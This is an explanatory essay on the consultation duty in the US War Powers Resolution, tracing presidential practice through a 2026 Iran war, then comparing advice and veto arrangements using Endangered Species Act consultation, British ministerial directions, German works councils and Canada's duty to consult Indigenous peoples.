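The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 American law, requires the president to consult Congress before sending troops into combat. It sets no waiting period, but a president who sends troops without Congress's approval must withdraw them after about two months unless Congress then approves. The consultation requirement has proved even weaker than the deadline.

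The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. People have long disagreed about whether the president may send forces into combat abroad on his own authority. During the Vietnam War, most members of Congress came to think that presidents had taken too much of this power, and Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto.

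### Consult, report, withdraw

The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains the law section by section. Section 3 requires the president "in every possible instance" to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities or situations where hostilities are imminent, and to keep consulting while the forces remain there.

If Congress has not declared war, section 4 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. He must explain why he sent them, what legal authority he had, and the operation's expected scope and duration. He must also report some lesser deployments, such as sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, but only actual or imminent hostilities, covered by section 4(a)(1), trigger the law's 60-day limit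 on operations Congress has not authorized.

On paper, Section 5 then requires the president to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. He may take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to leave safely. The 60 days run even if he was required to report hostilities and did not.

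Congress also gave itself the power to order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an immigration law because a measure must go to the president to have legal force. Congress then set up a fast route through the Senate for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. It passed two of these, on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and President Trump vetoed both. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls this an inversion of the Constitution, because starting a war should take a majority of Congress and stopping one now takes two-thirds of each chamber.

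### A duty to ask nobody in particular

Section 3 does not name anyone the president must consult. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), the House bill named the congressional leadership and the relevant committees, but House and Senate negotiators dropped this to allow more flexibility.

The House committee wrote in its report on the War Powers Resolution that consultation meant more than "merely being informed". The decision had to be still pending, the president had to take part himself, and members of Congress had to receive all the relevant information and give their advice or, in some cases, their approval. Section 3 of the resolution includes none of these requirements, and the president judges when consultation is possible.

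The law also provides no penalty for failing to consult. A president who consults nobody faces the same 60-day limit as one who consults every committee chairman. The 48-hour report does not have to mention consultation, so these reports may not show whom presidents consulted or when.

### Told or asked

The disagreement about what consultation means began in May 1975, when Cambodian patrol boats seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Ford ordered his forces to retake it. He had congressional leaders notified before the operation started, but too late for them to influence it. His administration maintained that this notice satisfied section 3. The prevailing view in Congress was that the president had to seek its opinion, and take it into account, before deciding.

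President Carter told Congress even less in April 1980, when he sent forces to rescue American hostages in Iran. Shortly before the attempt, he outlined plans for a rescue to the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, without saying that it had begun. Byrd could have given an opinion, but he did not know that Carter had already decided. The administration argued that a rescue was not an act of force against Iran and that the mission depended on total surprise. Frank Church, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, replied that Congress should have a chance to take part in such decisions and that a president should not judge alone whether to consult.

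Congress expressed its views on the 1999 Kosovo war mostly after the campaign had begun. Representative Tom Campbell used the War Powers Resolution's fast-track procedures to force a debate and votes after President Clinton had committed American forces. The bombing lasted 78 days without the specific authorization the resolution requires, although POGO's *Trump Must Justify Iran War to Congress Now* notes that Congress took several actions indicating support.

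President Obama said in a televised speech that he had authorized the March 2011 bombing of Libya after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress. But by the time he consulted them, the United States had already voted at the United Nations for the resolution that permitted force, so the leaders were probably commenting on a decision that would have been hard to reverse.

On June 21, 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next morning, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the administration had notified Congress once the planes were safely out, and that this met the notification requirements of the War Powers Resolution. It may have, but section 3 imposes a separate duty to consult Congress before an attack. Trump reported the strikes to Congress on June 23 and relied only on his constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research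 Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025). Some members of Congress supported his decision, and others criticized him for not seeking authorization.

Trump began a much larger war with Iran on February 28, 2026. *Democrats’ Plan to End Funding for Iran War Leaves Open What* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he did so without input from Congress. He reported to Congress on March 2. In late November, Senator Jacky Rosen, a member of the Foreign Relations Committee, was still asking the administration to "come and talk with us and consult with us", although section 3 requires consultation to continue until the fighting ends.

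### How presidents avoid the clock

Presidents sent Congress 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only Ford's report on the *Mayaguez* cited the provision that triggers the 60-day deadline. The operation was already over when he sent it, so the deadline made no difference.

The total has grown since then, with reports on several clashes with Iranian forces since 2019 and on the first of Trump's strikes on alleged drug boats in September 2025. But presidents have kept to the old wording. In March 2026 Trump described his report on a full-scale war only as "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", without citing the provision. The law starts the clock anyway when there are hostilities, but a president who has used vague wording can more easily argue later that there were none.

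The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of wars. During the Iran–Iraq War, the Reagan administration treated at least ten months of clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents, which let it restart the clock with each one. The Obama administration at first did something similar with its strikes on Islamic State in 2014, sometimes filing reports only days apart. Brian Finucane, a lawyer who has written on war powers, calls this practice "salami slicing".

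Presidents can also argue that an operation does not count as hostilities. The House committee meant the word to cover a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that "hostilities" meant units actively exchanging fire with enemy forces. Obama went further over Libya, against the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. His administration argued that even airstrikes were not hostilities when the mission was limited, the force used was modest, and there was little risk to Americans or of escalation.

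The Trump administration used this argument in November 2025 to continue the boat strikes past the deadline. It claimed that the boats' crews were too far away to endanger Americans. Just Security points out that the administration had reported the same kind of strike in September, and that only the hostilities provision of the reporting rule could have applied. This reading of "hostilities" weakens the duty to consult as well as the deadline, because section 3 depends on the same word. The president would have to consult Congress less when Americans face less danger, however many people the strikes kill.

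### What presidents say in their defense

Nixon argued in 1973 that the deadline was unconstitutional because it let Congress limit the president's powers without voting. Later officials added that a fixed end date shows an enemy how long it has to hold out. The usual reply is that the president has no independent power to commit the country to war, so Congress takes no power from him by declining to approve one. The law does recognize his power to respond to an attack on the United States or its forces.

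The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that every president since 1973 had considered the resolution an unconstitutional infringement on his authority. The government's lawyers have often been more moderate. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose the 60-day limit and said in 1993 that the limit would be constitutional in most circumstances. In 2011 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the administration was not challenging the law's constitutionality. Presidents' objections are therefore stronger against the concurrent resolution than against the deadline. The duty to consult seems the easiest part to defend, since the president remains free to reject Congress's advice.

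Secrecy is a better reason for not consulting Congress, but it usually justifies consulting fewer members rather than none. A leak before the 1980 hostage rescue could have killed the hostages and the rescuers, yet Carter trusted Byrd with the outline of the plan and could have told him the rest. Members of Congress later proposed a small group that the president could consult without telling all 535 legislators.

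Speed matters most when the enemy attacks first, and the words "every possible instance" already allow for that. It was a weak excuse for not consulting Congress in June 2025, because the president could choose when to attack, as with a first nuclear strike. The bombers flew from Missouri, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Flawed War Powers Report on Iran*, and Trump had already sent additional forces to the Middle East.

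### Why courts stay out

Members of Congress have repeatedly sued to enforce the War Powers Resolution and lost without a ruling on whether the president broke it. In 1981, eleven members sued over the military advisers President Reagan had sent to El Salvador, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to 29. Another 29 members asked to intervene against the suit, arguing that Congress could vote to end the assistance if it wanted to. The judge dismissed the case, leaving Congress and the president to decide whether the advisers faced hostilities. When members sued over the 1983 invasion of Grenada, another judge refused to rule until Congress as a whole had used its own remedies, and an appeals court found the case moot because the invasion was over.

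These rulings make it hard for a minority in Congress, the group most likely to sue, to win in court, because judges want evidence that Congress as a whole opposes the president. A majority that opposed him would have less need to sue. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, still thinks litigation is less hopeless than it was. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. Plaintiffs must still show that the war harmed them personally. Service members could do so most easily, but their superiors can end the case by reassigning them, and professional soldiers may be reluctant to sue because they have careers to protect.

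### The Iran war and Congress

The sixtieth day after the March 2 report was May 1, 2026. Trump wrote to Congress that day that the hostilities had "terminated" because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. But the U.S. Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 an American destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship. At an event in Florida the same day as the letter, Trump said, "We're in a war". Earlier presidents had also claimed that hostilities had paused, but Anderson notes that they usually did so for episodes they could present as separate, with no clear expectation of more fighting.

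The deadline changed at least one vote. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, backed a withdrawal resolution on April 30 because she considered the war unlawful once the 60 days had passed. The measure failed, but opposition grew over the following weeks.

| Vote on Iran in 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| House, April 16 | Failed, 213–214 | Anderson |
| Senate, April 30 | Failed, 47–50 | Anderson |
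| Senate, May 19, to release a resolution from committee | Passed, 50–47 | Anderson |
| Senate, June 23, on a resolution the House had passed | Passed | CBS News |
| Senate, September 24 | Failed, 49–50 | Scripps News |
| Senate, November, after the midterm elections | Failed, 48–51 | CBS News |

The June measure was the first concurrent resolution of its kind to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Trump ignored it, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, and the White House argued that it was invalid. In July, as the war escalated again, the House narrowly passed a second resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one, according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026).

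The Senate still lacked a majority for an Iran war powers resolution in November, after Republican losses in elections where voters named the war among their main concerns. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported a resolution in September, voted against the next one. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes him as saying that the resolution did not go to the president, "so it's just a statement from Congress". He said he had already made that statement and preferred to work through the budget.

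Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, argues that such resolutions can have legal effects without the force of law. The most obvious effect is in court, where the June vote is the kind of collective opposition that judges had found missing in earlier cases. On September 24, an Iranian-American advocacy group sued, asking a federal court to declare the war unconstitutional. The group bases its claim of injury on harm to its members' relatives in Iran, but Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* notes that courts often dismiss such suits for lack of a direct injury. Eight Iranian civilians who had lost family members joined the case in November. Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* reports that the plaintiffs have since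 asked for a quick ruling without a trial.

By early December, the dispute had shifted to war funding. The government's funding was due to run out on December 11, and three Democratic senators proposed barring the Pentagon from paying for any use of force against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorized it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ديمقراطيون يسعون إلى قطع تمويل الحرب على إيران* (2026) reports that the amendment would still let American forces defend themselves, but the Pentagon would have to tell Congress within three days what it spent on self-defense. Republicans rejected the wording, though some were open to a compromise. Some Democrats also hesitated. Senator Mark Kelly worried about leaving the country worse off than before the war, according to Common Dreams' *Critics Warn Against Democrats Feigning Opposition to Trump’s Iran War* (2026), which is sympathetic to the war's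 opponents.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, explains that they will lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster (a minority's power to block a vote) or a presidential veto. They will need to attach limits to a bill that Trump wants. Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب*, summarizing an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, lists earlier conflicts in which Congress did this, including Vietnam and Cambodia in 1973, Angola in 1976 and Somalia in 1993. Presidents and some judges have treated money for a war as approval of it, so Congress would need to state in the bill that funding does not authorize the war.

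### Has the law changed how presidents fight?

Anderson argues that presidents practice "conspicuous compliance" by interpreting the War Powers Resolution in their own favor, then adjusting the pace and size of operations to fit that interpretation. In 2026 the administration called its naval mission in the Strait of Hormuz temporary and defensive, terms that matched earlier legal arguments about the resolution's time limit. Truthout's *Decades of Congressional Inaction Contributed to Illegal US Israeli War on Iran*, an article critical of the war, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration was following parts of the law to stay in good standing with Congress. Presidents would have little reason to file reports or invent narrow definitions if they did not care about the resolution.

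Grenada is one of the better examples of the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock changing an operation itself, not just how it was described. American troops landed on October 25, 1983, and a week later the House voted 403 to 23 that the clock had started. The White House replied that Congress need not act because combat troops would leave in time, and they were out by December 15, day 51. But Grenada is a small island, and Reagan might have withdrawn as quickly without a deadline. The 2026 ceasefire with Iran is even weaker evidence, because it began on day 38 and the blockade continued past day 60.

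President Reagan did not report hostilities in Lebanon under the War Powers Resolution, even after two Marines died in the fighting in August 1983. Congress determined that the law's 60-day limit had begun on August 29, but to get Reagan's signature it authorized the troops to stay for 18 months. That October, a suicide bomber killed 241 American service members, most of them Marines. American participation ended by March 1984, more than a year before the authorization expired, probably more because of the bombing than because of the law.

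The War Powers Resolution may make short wars easier to start. Some people read its 60-day limit as permission for a president to fight for any reason, as long as he finishes in time. The text explicitly grants no such authority, and the period seems mainly to give Congress time to decide whether to approve an operation it has not authorized. But the limit barely constrains a president planning a few days of bombing, and the duty to consult is the only part of the law that could affect his decision.

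If the 60-day deadline shortens wars, unauthorized operations should end unusually often in the weeks just before it, while operations authorized by Congress should not. Few unauthorized operations have lasted long enough for this comparison to mean much, and presidents can influence the result by splitting one war into several. A cluster of very short operations would prove little, because a raid like the one to free the *Mayaguez* would be short anyway. Counting operations would also miss any that a president decided not to begin.

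Records of how presidents planned their operations would be more direct evidence. They could show whether advisers rejected a larger plan or set an earlier end date with the clock in mind. They could also show whether anyone asked a member of Congress for an opinion before the president decided, which the 48-hour reports do not.

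## Advice, concurrence and veto compared

A missile officer can stop a launch by refusing to turn a key, while a president who consults Congress under section 3 of the War Powers Resolution is free to ignore its advice. A veto prevents more wrong acts than advice does, but it also blocks more sound ones.

### The arithmetic of objections

The trade-off depends on four quantities. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, d the chance that the consultee objects to a wrong proposal, and f the chance that it objects to a sound one. The heed rate, h, is the share of objections that the decider acts on, which is 100 percent under a veto. The share of all proposals that are wrong but still go ahead is e(1 − dh), and the share that are sound but blocked is (1 − e)fh.

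Suppose, for illustration, that a decider makes 1,000 proposals and 5 percent of them are wrong (e). The consultee objects to 60 percent of the wrong proposals (d) and 10 percent of the sound ones (f). That makes 30 objections to the 50 wrong proposals and 95 to the 950 sound ones. About three-quarters of the objections are mistaken, and most were also mistaken in the earlier arithmetic on second surgical opinions.

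| Arrangement | Wrong acts that go ahead | Sound acts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No consultation | 50 | 0 |
| Veto | 20 | 95 |
| Advice, heeded 30% of the time | 41 | About 29 |
| Advice, heeded for 80% of right objections and 20% of mistaken ones | 26 | 19 |

The veto prevents 30 wrong acts but blocks 95 sound ones, so it is better than no consultation only if a wrong act does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Advice that the decider heeds 30 percent of the time prevents nine wrong acts and blocks about 29 sound ones, which is the same ratio because both numbers rise in proportion to h. A decider who cannot tell good objections from bad ones would therefore do best to heed all of them if wrong acts are harmful enough to pass that threshold, and none if they are not.

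Advice works better than a veto when the decider can tell sound objections from mistaken ones. In the last row of the table, the decider prevents 24 wrong acts and blocks only 19 sound ones. Giving that consultee a veto would prevent six more wrong acts but block 76 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong act does about 13 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. An unjustified nuclear launch easily meets that condition, but most planning decisions and operations probably don't.

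A decider who is abusing the power may be least likely to accept the right objections, because accepting them would stop the abuse. If the decider accepted only 10 percent of them, 47 of the 50 wrong acts would go ahead instead of 26.

The arithmetic depends on d and f staying the same whatever force the answer has, and they may not. Second doctors in the state Medicaid programs, for example, may have objected less when an objection was binding. The arithmetic also counts a blocked proposal as lost, although the proposer can often return with a better version.

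### Why shared errors matter

The value of d can be much lower than the consultee's general skill suggests, because the consultee sees only proposals the decider has already judged acceptable. If both rely on the same faulty map or learned the same mistaken rule, the consultee will tend to approve the proposals that most need an objection.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong proposals result from the decider's own slips and 30 from a mistake that the consultee shares. The consultee objects to 60 percent of the slips but only 10 percent of the shared mistakes, 15 objections in all, so d falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. A veto would now let 35 wrong acts through and would still block 95 sound ones. Making the consultee's answer binding cannot correct this, because the consultee doesn't object to most of the shared mistakes. A consultee with different training or a separate source of facts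 would probably help more.

### Consultation under the Endangered Species Act

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act has produced the largest body of records on how advice works when it has nearly the force of a veto. A federal agency that builds, funds or permits a project must consider whether it might affect a protected species. If the agency finds no effect, it can go ahead without consulting anyone. Otherwise it consults one of two expert services, the Fish and Wildlife Service for land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine species and for fish such as salmon that migrate between rivers and the sea.

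Most consultations are informal and end when the service agrees that harm is unlikely. The others become formal, and the service writes a biological opinion on whether the project would "jeopardize" the species, meaning appreciably reduce its chance of survival, or damage habitat that the government has designated as critical to it. If it would, the service looks for "reasonable and prudent alternatives", changes that would avoid the jeopardy and that the agency could afford and carry out. The opinion is formally advisory, but agencies rarely go ahead with a project that the service expects to cause jeopardy, as *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen, 2013) explains.

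Consultation has stopped very few projects outright. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from 2008 to April 2015. None stopped or extensively altered a project. Only 6,829 were formal, and only two ended in a jeopardy finding, one for a Forest Service plan to drop fire retardant on national forests and the other for a water project in California's Central Valley that threatened the delta smelt, a small fish. According to HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*, the service cleared the fire retardant plan after a revised consultation and let the water project proceed with minor concessions.

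The marine figures are similar. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, studied 24,893 consultations from 2000 to 2017. The National Marine Fisheries Service found jeopardy in 72 of them, or 0.3 percent, and in each of those 72 the project could proceed if its sponsor adopted the alternatives.

These figures could mean that the rule is weak. Owen read 138 biological opinions closely. About a third predicted that the species' habitat would get worse, and four-fifths expected the project to harm some of the protected animals at least partly by changing their habitat, yet none concluded that the project would jeopardize the species. The services described every loss of habitat as minor, sometimes unconvincingly in Owen's view. Many species are in trouble because of hundreds of small losses, so a service that judges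 each project separately can approve all of them while the species declines.

Jeopardy findings also used to be much more common. *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (Li, 2017), a statement to a House subcommittee, cites an earlier study that counted 350 among about 2,000 formal consultations between 1987 and 1991, with 18 projects stopped. Two consultations produced 63 percent of the 350. Even without them, about 6 or 7 percent of formal consultations ended in a jeopardy finding, against 0.03 percent in the later period. Li said he was concerned that the service, short of money and under political pressure, might be approving projects that it should have changed further. He worked for Defenders of Wildlife, an advocacy group that favors strong protection, but he was testifying that consultation worked well, and this concern did not help that argument.

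A more favorable reading is that the services bargain early and settle most objections before writing an opinion. Biologists at the services told Owen that they routinely asked agencies to change their project descriptions, and the written opinions do not show these changes. Nearly all the opinions he read also required some measure to limit the harm. Many of the biologists thought an official critical habitat designation gave them more leverage in negotiating these conditions. If this reading is right, the threat of a jeopardy finding is usually enough, and the services seldom need to issue one.

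Agencies may also have learned to propose less harmful projects without being asked. In 2013, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers wrote a conservation plan for three protected species on the lower Mississippi, where it manages floods and shipping. Five months later it committed to the plan's measures, and the Fish and Wildlife Service found no jeopardy. Li doubted that such foresight could explain all the missing jeopardy findings, because some of the projects were highly controversial and their sponsors cared mainly about getting them built.

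Early bargaining has the most direct evidence because the people who do it described it, although they had reason to think well of their own work. It cannot easily explain the fall in jeopardy findings since the early 1990s unless it also became more common or more effective. HeraldNet quotes Li as saying that weaker enforcement, better negotiation and better proposals had probably all played a part.

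The marine study suggests what would happen without the expert service. The agencies and the service agreed on the likely harm in 79 percent of cases. In 22 consultations, covering 14 species, the agency had expected no effect or no adverse effect and the service found jeopardy. Without the service, those projects would have gone ahead unchanged. Evans and colleagues assumed that the service was right whenever the two disagreed, which is reasonable because its staff are specialists, but may not always be true.

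They also report that when the agency and the service disagreed, the agency had underestimated the harm 71 percent of the time. Their table of findings for individual species seems to show the opposite. The agency expected more harm than the service did in about 11,100 findings and less in about 3,500. Counting by consultation instead of by species might explain the difference, but the 71 percent figure should be treated with caution. The 22 cases are stronger evidence, and they matter more because they involved the greatest potential harm.

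None of these studies can supply values for d, f or h. Nobody knows which projects would have endangered a species, and objections that the two sides settle in conversation leave few records. A heed rate based on the formal jeopardy findings would be close to 100 percent, but it would cover fewer than one case in 300.

The missing records also make it hard to tell how much consultation burdens sound projects. For 2008 to 2015, Malcom and Li found that the median formal consultation took 62 days and the median informal one 13. Lawyers at Nossaman, whose clients include utilities and trade associations, accepted these figures but replied that a short consultation can still be burdensome, and that the service itself decides when the formal period begins. The government does not collect data on what agencies and developers spend to comply. The lawyers' objection is sound, but without such data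 the rule's critics cannot show that the burden is large either.

### The exemption of 2026

An agency that cannot get past a jeopardy finding can ask for an exemption from the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad". Congress created it in 1978, after a small fish, the snail darter, had halted a dam in Tennessee. Its members include the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the Army, and the heads of two agencies. An exemption ordinarily requires a public hearing, a written report and at least five votes. The committee must find that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses, and it must order measures to limit the harm. Li counts three meetings and two exemptions before 2026. The second exemption, in 1992, allowed logging in the Oregon habitat of the northern spotted owl, but the sponsors later withdrew the request,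 according to PBS News' *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*.

The process is much shorter if the secretary of defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, a phrase that Congress did not define, because the committee must then grant it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee first used this provision on March 31, 2026, when it exempted the federal oil and gas program in the Gulf of Mexico.

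The National Marine Fisheries Service had found in May 2025 that the program was likely to jeopardize the endangered Rice's whale because ships might strike and kill the animals. But it had also identified a technological system for reducing the strikes, an alternative that would let the drilling continue. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited in his findings the risk that a court would throw out the service's opinion and disrupt production. Committee members generally thought his finding left them no discretion, and they voted unanimously for the exemption. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the exemption, asserts in *'Extinction Committee' Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the government had not denied any permit or rejected any development plan in the Gulf because of the act.

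The exemption removed both the duty to consult and the ban on jeopardizing species. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision* that the exemption does not affect the Marine Mammal Protection Act, a separate law that still protects the whale. In June 2026 a federal court in Maryland dismissed a lawsuit over the 2025 opinion as moot, because the opinion no longer governed anything.

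Challenges to the exemption have not produced a ruling on whether Hegseth's finding was justified. A federal court in Washington dismissed three lawsuits in eight days in November, holding each time that only appeals courts could hear them, according to dpa-AFX's *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026). Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that environmental groups had 60 days to appeal and had already withdrawn their petitions in the Fifth Circuit, an appeals court. Oil and gas interests still have a case there, due for argument on January 6, 2027, but it concerns only whether the committee can attach conditions to an exemption.

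The ordinary route to an exemption is a strict form of override with reasons, because a separate body has to accept the reasons in public. On the government's reading of the security clause, one official can override the expert service for a whole industry, and the committee's vote is a formality. The strength of a consultee's near-veto depends on the easiest way around it. Nobody used the security clause from 1978 until 2026.

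### Ministerial directions in Britain

In British government departments, a minister can override the official they must consult on spending without anyone else's agreement, but has to do so in writing. The department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If the accounting officer considers a minister's spending proposal unlawful, improper, poor value or unworkable, the official must object and ask for a written direction. If the minister issues one, the official has to carry it out but is no longer responsible for the choice. The papers go to the public auditor, and the department normally publishes the direction.

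In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official in charge of British overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because he thought it a bad investment. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, directed him to proceed. Auditors later reported on the spending, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful in a case brought by a campaign group. In 2015 the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary advised against giving £3 million to Kids Company, a children's charity. Ministers directed the department to pay, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money.

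People remember these cases because the spending went wrong, so the cases probably overstate how often officials are right. In 2020 ministers issued a series of directions for emergency Covid support. Officials often could not show in time that a scheme would be good value, but that did not necessarily mean they thought the minister should reject it.

The published directions also include only the objections that ministers rejected. When a minister drops a plan because the permanent secretary is about to ask for a direction, there is usually nothing to publish, so nobody can calculate a heed rate. Publication probably has its main effect at this point, before a direction is issued. A minister who rejects a correct objection may later have to explain the decision to auditors and a parliamentary committee, while rejecting a mistaken one carries little risk. The rule therefore gives ministers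 a reason to sort good objections from bad ones, and that sorting made advice better than a veto in the arithmetic.

### Works councils in Germany

Under German employment law, where workers have elected a works council, a body that represents them in dealings with management, the employer must hear the council before every dismissal and explain the reasons. The employer is free to reject the council's advice, but a dismissal without this hearing is void, however good the reasons were. German courts can also treat a seriously incomplete explanation as no hearing at all, so giving the council only a name and a date is not enough.

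For an ordinary dismissal, the council has one week to respond, and its silence counts as agreement. The employer can go ahead over an objection. But if the council objects on a ground listed in the law, such as that the worker could do another job in the company, and the worker sues, the employer must usually keep the worker on while the court decides whether the dismissal is valid.

Council members need protection because they work for the employer they may have to oppose. An employer can normally dismiss a council member only for serious misconduct, and then only if the council agrees or a court overrides its refusal. The law gives the council an advisory role in most dismissals, but something close to a veto over the dismissal of its own members.

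The economists Boris Hirsch, Thorsten Schank and Claus Schnabel found in 2010, using linked records of German employers and workers, that workers in firms with a council were less likely to leave their jobs, including for unemployment, as one would expect if the hearings prevented some dismissals. However, councils also influence working hours, transfers and layoffs, and firms with councils differ from other firms in size and much else. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference results from the hearing, or whether employers had good reason to end the jobs that were saved, which would make them blocked sound acts in the arithmetic.

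A sanction for skipping the hearing guarantees only that the hearing takes place. An employer who has already decided can send the council a complete explanation, wait a week and dismiss the worker. Having to give full reasons may still prevent some careless or dishonest dismissals, since the employer must commit to an account that a court can later examine.

### Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples

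In Canada, how much the government must consult Indigenous peoples depends on what is at stake. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the duty to consult in 2004, in a case the Haida Nation brought over logging rights on islands off British Columbia. The duty applies when the government knows, or should know, that an Indigenous people may have a right or a claim to land, and the government is considering something that might harm that right or claim. The people do not have to prove the claim first, which matters because proof can take decades and the forest might be gone by then.

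If the claim is weak and the likely harm is small, the government may only have to give notice and discuss any response. If the claim is strong and the harm serious, it may have to take submissions, give written reasons and change the plan to reduce the harm. The court held that this duty does not give the claimants a veto. Once a people has proved title to the land, the government generally needs its consent, or must meet a demanding legal standard to justify acting without it.

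Courts enforce the duty by cancelling approvals. In 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval of Northern Gateway, an oil pipeline planned to run from Alberta to the Pacific coast, because the government had consulted First Nations inadequately in the last stage before its decision. The government rejected the project later that year, though the ruling was probably not the only reason. Justin Trudeau, who became prime minister in 2015, had campaigned against the pipeline.

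The same court quashed the approval of another pipeline, the Trans Mountain expansion, in August 2018. It found that the government's representatives had largely recorded the concerns of First Nations without seriously discussing them. The government consulted again, added measures to address some of the concerns and approved the expansion a second time in June 2019. Several First Nations challenged the new approval and lost in 2020, when the court repeated that the duty to consult did not give them a veto. Oil began to flow through the new line in 2024.

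The Trans Mountain ruling delayed the government by about ten months and led to some changes but did not stop the project, roughly as one would expect from a duty with advisory force and a strong sanction. Still, the risk of delay can give First Nations more leverage than the formal duty suggests. A company that could lose its approval after hiring crews and borrowing money has a reason to reach an agreement with them beforehand, and many Canadian mining and pipeline companies do so. Some of these agreements share revenue or guarantee jobs, so the people who signed did not necessarily think the project harmless.

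## Anticipatory effects and how to measure whether a duty works

An anticipatory effect is a change in what people propose because they expect review. For example, Canadian companies that reach agreements with First Nations before seeking approval for a mine or pipeline are responding to a consultation they expect. If they succeed, the consultation will produce few objections, so the effect will not appear in a record of objections.

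### The refusal-rate fallacy

People often judge a duty to consult by how often the consultee says no. A low refusal rate alone does not prove that the review is a formality, as critics claim, or that the proposals are sound, as the people who run the review claim.

The rate at which a consultee objects to proposals does not show how well it reviews them. Suppose the consultees at two agencies each object to 20 of every 1,000 proposals, a rate of 2 percent. In the first agency, 100 of the proposals are wrong and the consultee picks its 20 at random, so on average only two of the objections are right and 98 wrong proposals go through. In the second, the proposers know what the consultee looks for and have already dropped nearly everything doubtful. Only 20 proposals are wrong, and the consultee catches them all.

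In the notation used above to compare advice with veto, the refusal rate is ed + (1 − e)f. The agency with the worthless review has e = 0.1 and d = f = 0.02, and the other has e = 0.02, d = 1 and f = 0, so both have a refusal rate of 0.02. We cannot work out three unknowns from one observed rate, so the two jeopardy findings in 88,290 consultations under the Endangered Species Act are consistent with several explanations.

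A high refusal rate is also ambiguous. In the union health fund that Worner and colleagues studied, second doctors did not confirm 41 percent of proposed plastic and reconstructive operations, compared with 9 percent of operations overall. The second doctors may have been catching bad proposals, but plastic surgeons may also have given less thought to the coming review than other surgeons did, or the second doctors may have applied a stricter standard to operations that looked cosmetic.

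The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions, a phrase that appears in a chapter title of his *Man and His Government*. The idea is that people who depend on someone's approval work out what that person would object to and avoid proposing it. An official who never sends the minister a plan the minister would reject is under the minister's influence, even if the minister has never rejected anything. Counting only orders and refusals would miss that influence.

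A duty to consult can change what people propose before any consultation takes place, which health insurers call the sentinel effect. Defenders of a useless rule that never stops anything can therefore always claim that it deterred bad proposals. To test that claim, researchers need to estimate what people would have proposed without the rule.

### What the files show and what the total shows

In an invented example, surgeons propose 1,000 operations a year to an insurer's patients, and the patients have all of them. The insurer then requires a second opinion. The table compares this insurer with a similar one of the same size that has no such rule.

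| | Before | After, with second opinions | After, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations proposed | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Not confirmed by the second doctor | – | 90 | – |
| Not confirmed but done anyway | – | 40 | – |
| Operations done | 1,000 | 850 | 950 |

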